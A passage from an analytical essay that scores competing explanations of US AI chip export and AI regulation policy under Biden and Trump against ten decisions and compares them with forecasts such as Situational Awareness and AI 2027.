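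A race for market share would be closer to the real contest, but the H200 sales would look worse by that standard. They were supposed to keep China dependent on American chips, and Beijing has shown that it will forgo computing power to avoid that dependence. The better opportunities would be in countries that have not yet chosen a supplier, where American models that can suddenly become unavailable have to compete with Chinese models that customers can download and keep.

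## How the readings score across the cases

To work out what American officials were trying to do, we have to compare what they did with what each reading predicts, because China's aims do not settle the question. The table does this for ten American decisions or groups of decisions. M stands for muddling through in Lindblom's sense, D for the denial version of the race reading, and S for the market-share version. A plus means officials did what the reading predicts, a minus means they did something it rules out, and a question mark means the evidence is thin or points both ways.

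| Decision | Direction | Size | What gave way | Agencies | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China, 2022–24 | M+ D+ S− | M? D+ S− | M? D? S− | M+ D+ S− | M? D+ S− |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | M+ D+ S− | M− D+ S− | M− D+ S− | M? D+ S− | M+ D+ S− |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | M+ D+ S− | M+ D+ S− | M− D+ S− | M? D? S? | M+ D? S− |
| Diffusion Rule shelved and partly replaced, 2025–26 | M+ D− S− | M+ D? S? | M− D− S− | M− D− S− | M? D? S? |
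| H20 sales, July 2025 | M− D− S+ | M+ D− S? | M? D− S? | M? D? S? | M− D− S− |
| AI Action Plan, 2025–26 | M+ D− S+ | M+ D− S− | M? D− S− | M? D− S+ | M− D? S+ |
| Affiliates Rule and its suspension, 2025–26 | M− D− S− | M? D? S? | M+ D− S? | M− D− S− | M? D− S− |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | M+ D− S+ | M− D− S? | M+ D− S? | M? D− S− | M− D− S− |
| Deregulation and state AI laws, 2025–26 | M+ D? S? | M? D? S? | M+ D− S− | M− D− S− | M? D− S− |
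| Controls on AI models, 2026 | M− D− S− | M? D? S− | M? D? S− | M− D− S− | M− D− S− |

Published rules reveal little about how agencies quarrelled under Biden, but The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. It reports that before the October 2023 rule, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the other three agencies and the White House rejected the idea. The agencies quarrelled and then settled, as Lindblom would expect, but they settled on withholding the chip, which also supports the denial version. The Wire China also reports that Biden had approved the first controls by early 2022, months before China's military exercises around Taiwan that August made officials hurry.

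The score for the H20 sales is open to dispute. A Trump official told The Wire China that the administration had still put controls on a chip that needed no licence under Biden. That is true, and compared with January 2025 the H20 did become harder to sell. But the July decision replaced a ban, and compared with the ban it gave China more. (Former Biden officials say they would have got around to banning the chip, which is easy to say afterwards.)

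### How the count changes

Each entry below gives hits, misses and unclear results, in that order.

| Cases counted | Muddling through | Denial version | Market-share version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten decisions | 17, 16, 17 | 12, 26, 12 | 5, 33, 12 |
| Biden only | 4, 2, 4 | 9, 0, 1 | 0, 10, 0 |
| Trump only | 13, 14, 13 | 3, 26, 11 | 5, 23, 12 |
| All, with the H20 and H200 decisions as one case | 13, 12, 15 | 9, 21, 10 | 4, 27, 9 |
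| Trump only, with the H20 and H200 decisions as one case | 9, 10, 11 | 0, 21, 9 | 4, 17, 9 |

Muddling through has the most hits, but it has about as many misses as hits. The denial version is right on nine of ten counts under Biden and three of forty under Trump, so its combined score looks mediocre. All three hits under Trump come from the H20 ban in his first months. The market-share version gets most of its few hits from the Action Plan, which is mainly about customers outside China.

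The H20 ban, the H20 sales and the H200 sales all belong to one dispute over Nvidia's business in China, so counting them separately counts that dispute three times. In the last two rows, they count as a single case, with the result that at least two of the three decisions gave. This doesn't change the ranking, but it leaves the denial version with no hits under Trump.

These numbers are inexact because the tests overlap and another reader would score some entries differently. But even if every unclear result under Trump counted as a hit, both versions of the race reading would still have more misses than hits. The score for muddling through should count for somewhat less because its predictions are looser. It is easier to find "a little of each" in a compromise than to find a government refusing billions of dollars in sales.

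The test that deserves the most weight is which goal gives way when goals conflict. On that test, muddling through has three hits and three misses, the denial version has two hits and six misses, and the market-share version has no hits and seven misses. Officials never clearly put selling more American technology first when it clearly conflicted with another goal.

All three readings miss in ten places, all under Trump. Four of the ten concern agencies that worked against one another. Drift predicts results like these, but so do several rival explanations.

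### What forecasters expected

Forecasters' predictions from before the events are a useful second check, because anyone who scores decisions afterwards can fit the scores to a favourite theory.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI). One essay, *IV. The Project*, forecasts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In this scenario, the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democracies form a coalition. This is the strongest form of the race reading, but Aschenbrenner did not expect a smooth start. He compared the government's likely response to its handling of Covid, which it ignored until March 2020 before spending trillions. He thought it would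 be "incredibly late and hamfisted" until something frightening happened, perhaps an AI hacking critical systems by itself.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checks the essays against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true, gained support or were on course. Most of the political ones had not. No merger had happened, Congress had not provided trillions, no coordinated coalition had formed, and Washington had loosened its export controls. Dubach calls the political claims "prescriptions", but Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was descriptive, so it is fair to grade them as forecasts.

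Three weeks after Dubach's cut-off, the government reacted to a frightening capability. The reaction was clumsy, as Aschenbrenner expected, but it produced a private letter and a review procedure, and the mobilisation he expected to follow had not begun by December 2026. His deadline has not passed, and he allowed for years of inattention before a sudden turn, so the lack of a project so far counts only mildly against him. The H200 licences count more against him, since a government preparing for such a project would be unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware first.

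*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which China's leaders start to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and gather their chips at one protected site beside a nuclear power station. The Pentagon, slowed by its own bureaucracy, expands its contracts with the leading American company. Early in 2027 the president learns of a model that hacks almost as well as the best humans. Technology leaders warn him against nationalising the company, and he takes their advice and puts off major action. Later that year Washington tightens its chip controls.

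The scenario is most accurate about the president. In May 2026 Trump put off the order on model reviews after technology leaders objected, nine months earlier than in the scenario. The scenario has been wrong about China so far. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, finds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. The scenario's account of 2025 and 2026 also contains nothing like the H20 and H200 licences.

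FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who had worked on the scenario's timelines, is more generous. It notes that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025 and later blacklisted the company, and likens this to a passage in which the government sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. The resemblance is loose, because in the scenario individuals lose their jobs at a company the government supports, whereas the real government turned on the company itself. AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), puts progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, but it hardly covers governments.

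Export control specialists also expected a more determined government. A former Commerce official described to The Wire China a "pretty unified sense" that Trump's team would be stricter than Biden's, especially on China. By the time of that interview, in 2025, many of the expected measures had not been introduced.

Few forecasters predicted drift, and those who did looked only months ahead. A former official who had served under both presidents said in the same 2025 article that the administration would do little on export controls until it had finished most of its trade business. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seemed to prove this wrong when it issued the Affiliates Rule that September, but Trump then suspended the rule for a trade truce. Seventeen days before the letter to Anthropic, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that the White House would overreach. These forecasts were easier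 to make than Aschenbrenner's because the pattern was already visible. Still, forecasters did better when they considered how the administration makes decisions rather than what it ought to want.

### Deal-making

In *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026), Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University, argues that the administration is selling access to American technology instead of competing. She describes how Trump first asked Nvidia and AMD for 20% of their Chinese chip revenue, settled for 15% after bargaining with Jensen Huang, and then asked for 25% on a better chip. South Korea had almost unrestricted access under the Diffusion Rule but now faces conditions that include investing in American data centres. Commerce officials cite the Gulf agreements as the template.

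If officials are selling access, they should put a price on every opening, charge more for better goods, and keep controls easy to trade away. Neither main reading predicts this, since one rules out the sale and the other rules out the surcharge. Prices did appear and rise, and the administration left the 15% arrangement out of the regulations. It also traded its restriction on chip-design software for rare earths. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had until then always denied using export controls for economic leverage.

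Deal-making does not easily explain why Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line, remained banned from sale to China. In August 2025 Trump said he might allow Nvidia to sell China a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. Nvidia wanted the sale, and a cut of it would have been worth more than a cut of H200 sales. Deal-making also does little to explain decisions that involved no sale, such as the lawsuits against state AI laws or the June letter.

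Bauerle Danzman adds that deal-makers benefit from weak agencies, because rules that experts have written and defended are hard to bargain away. BIS did lose at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences, according to The Wire China. But the administration also asked Congress to raise the bureau's budget by 59%, which would be surprising if it wanted the bureau to be weak.

The political scientists Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon go further and treat private gain as central to Trump's foreign policy. Harriman Institute's *Alexander Cooley on Trump's Age of Kleptocracy for Foreign Affairs* (2026) summarises their view that analysts who look for a coherent foreign policy are making a "category error". Nexon argues in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Kleptocracy Destroys, Kleptocracy Builds* (2026) that Trump has used foreign policy mainly to enrich himself, raise his status and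 benefit a small circle.

The Emirati chip agreement of May 2025 is their best AI case. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both G42, which was to receive some of the chips, and MGX, an investment firm that bought $2 billion of a digital currency from World Liberty Financial at about the same time. The founders of World Liberty include Trump, his sons and Steve Witkoff, the envoy who brokered the chip agreement. Fortune (2026) reports that two of the sheikh's lieutenants who signed a separate investment in World Liberty hold top positions at G42. It also quotes a spokesperson's reply that any link to decisions on chips is "100% false". A New York Times investigation, reprinted by World Trade Scanner as *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*, found no evidence that either side explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

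The conflict of interest is plain, but it does not establish why Washington agreed to the sale. In November 2025 the administration approved the same number of chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for G42, which suggests that the World Liberty purchase did not determine the allocation, unless Saudi investors offered something comparable. Nexon also reasonably concedes that the president's private interests sometimes coincide with the public good, so only a case in which the two diverge can test the theory. The H20, the H200 and the Affiliates Rule are not such cases, because in each a public bargain explains the decision about as well as private gain does. The private-gain theory therefore remains unproven for AI policy, although it can't be dismissed in the Emirati case.

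### Industry influence through the language of a race

Companies have an obvious reason to talk about China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

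*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that politicians in both parties talk about AI as a race, and argues that this has encouraged them to sacrifice regulation at home. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) traces how the idea spread in Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses tied lightly regulated AI to American values and to rivalry with other countries, and several senators then did the same. This order suggests that the witnesses influenced the senators, but it partly reflects how hearings work, since witnesses usually testify before senators question them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats.

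*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who wrote that Biden's senior team was "unusually blunt in private" about calculating every move to keep China from winning. This counts against the reading that the race was only a slogan, because we would then expect officials to believe in it less in private. The officials were talking to journalists at the end of their term and had a record to defend, so this is imperfect evidence of what they thought in 2022, but it is consistent with what they did.

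If companies' influence shapes policy, then opposite policies should come with the same slogan and the companies with the best access should win, which the main readings don't predict. The evidence on chips fits this well. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says they are needed to keep America ahead, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology. Transformer describes two networks. Biden's officials were close to Eric Schmidt, Anthropic's view of the world and research centres financed by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is also Transformer's main funder. Trump's officials came largely from the circle around Peter Thiel, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI. Chip policy changed when the second network replaced the first. Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying also rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025.

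Companies lost many of these fights, however. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, and the company failed to stop any of Biden's main rules. Under Trump, the H20 ban led Nvidia to announce a $5.5 billion charge, and senators of both parties rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. The first chip controls also came from researchers with a theory more than from companies with a product. Chris McGuire led research at a national commission that recommended such controls in 2021, and he and several analysts from a Georgetown University centre then joined the administration that imposed them. (McGuire's criticism of the H200 sales is therefore partly a defence of a policy he helped design.)

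Industry influence explains the vocabulary of AI policy better than its direction. To predict decisions, this reading would need a way to tell beforehand which companies will prevail when they disagree and when politicians will ignore all of them.

### Factions taking turns

In *Trump's AI Policy Is Indefensible*, Thompson describes a White House in which "barons" run separate fiefdoms and improvise. Thompson imagines that if Howard Lutnick had been in charge of AI instead of David Sacks, the United States might have been openly hostile to selling China good chips. If this account is right, policy on a subject should depend on who is in charge of it and change when that person leaves, and two offices may pursue incompatible policies at once.

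Some of the record fits this reading. In May 2025 Sacks said on social media that the Diffusion Rule had to go, and five days later the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule. He stepped down in March 2026, and by May officials had drafted the kind of model review he opposed. In early 2026 officials also withdrew a draft rule on worldwide chip sales. A former official cited by Tech Policy Press attributed the withdrawal to unresolved divisions over how to achieve AI dominance.

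Sacks and Lutnick disagreed even about how many chips China could make, the fact that separates the two versions of the race reading. The Wire China reports that in June 2025 Lutnick told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. Two months later Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export any.

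But officials did not consistently follow their camps' positions. Lutnick's department hurried the H200 licences through, reportedly resisted action against Megaspeed for a year, and imposed the harshest control of all on Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with the hostile gatekeeper Thompson imagined. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent recommended the revenue-sharing deal as a model for other companies and later attacked Commerce for being soft on China. Staff changes did not always lead to policy changes either. Trump fired David Feith, the technology director at the National Security Council, in April 2025, the same month the government banned the H20.

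Thompson also suggests a simpler motive, that Trump hates to see share prices fall. That would explain the tariff exemptions for about $34 billion a month of imported computers and parts, but not the decision to ban the H20 in a month when tariffs had already shaken the stock market.

### A reversal without a race for dominance

The European Union shows how much of this would happen without a drive for global dominance. It wants strong AI companies but does not say it is pursuing dominance. In 2026 it still postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Similar duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin in August 2028.

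The EU's official reason for changing the dates was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. Businesses had also complained about the cost, and American officials had criticised European digital rules. This is close to Lindblom's method, because the EU kept the law, found a fault in its timetable and changed the dates on terms its institutions could accept. So a government can retreat from AI rules without either racing or drifting, and the number of American reversals is poor evidence for any of the readings.

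The two cases differ in speed. The European Commission needed the consent of the European Parliament and the member states, which took about eight months. Trump's government banned the H20 and allowed it again in three months, partly because an American president can change export rules alone. But Biden had the same power and changed the rules in only one direction for more than two years, so the power allows sudden reversals but doesn't by itself lead to them.

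### A shared aim and improvised steps

Together, the rival explanations cover most of the ten results that all three readings miss. Deal-making explains four: the triggers of the H20 and H200 sales, the reversal of the Affiliates Rule, and the Commerce Department's reluctance to upset Beijing over rented computing power. Factions explain the four cases of agencies working against one another. The last two, the erratic direction of the controls on AI models and what triggered them, seem to result more from alarm.

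All of these explanations are consistent with officials being concerned about China. A shared aim can shape how officials describe policy and limit how far it goes, while they choose the particular steps in response to events. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the highest-end chips had to stay out of China but that Washington was not necessarily "cutting everything off". His statement predicted the H200 decision and the continuing ban on Blackwell chips better than either version of the race reading. The approach he described is also close to the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

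The language of dominance can justify nearly any step. In May 2026, when officials began to favour testing models before release, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (2026) that testing would help America dominate, because companies and the armed forces will not adopt systems they cannot trust. They may well be right, but a year earlier the same goal had been the argument against such tests. The Internet Governance Project (2026) finds both ideas in the June order, which praises the refusal to burden AI companies in its first section and sets up a government review of their models in its third. It concludes that the administration "wobbles" between fear of AI and fear of losing to China.

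Aim and improvisation combined differently under the two presidents. Under Biden, the aim determined which way each rule moved, and officials improvised over thresholds and loopholes. Under Trump, the aim ruled out little beyond selling the newest chips to China. Within that limit, policy could move either way, depending on a trade deadline, a scandal or a new model.

Like the simpler readings, a combined reading can explain too much, so it also has to rule something out. This one implies that Washington will keep Nvidia's best generation of chips from China, whatever anyone offers for it. Trump's remark about a weakened Blackwell chip shows how Washington could abandon that limit without openly reversing its policy. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told The Wire China that the B300, a Blackwell chip, would outperform the H100 even at half strength. Saif Khan, who helped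 design Biden's controls, said that unlimited sales of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.
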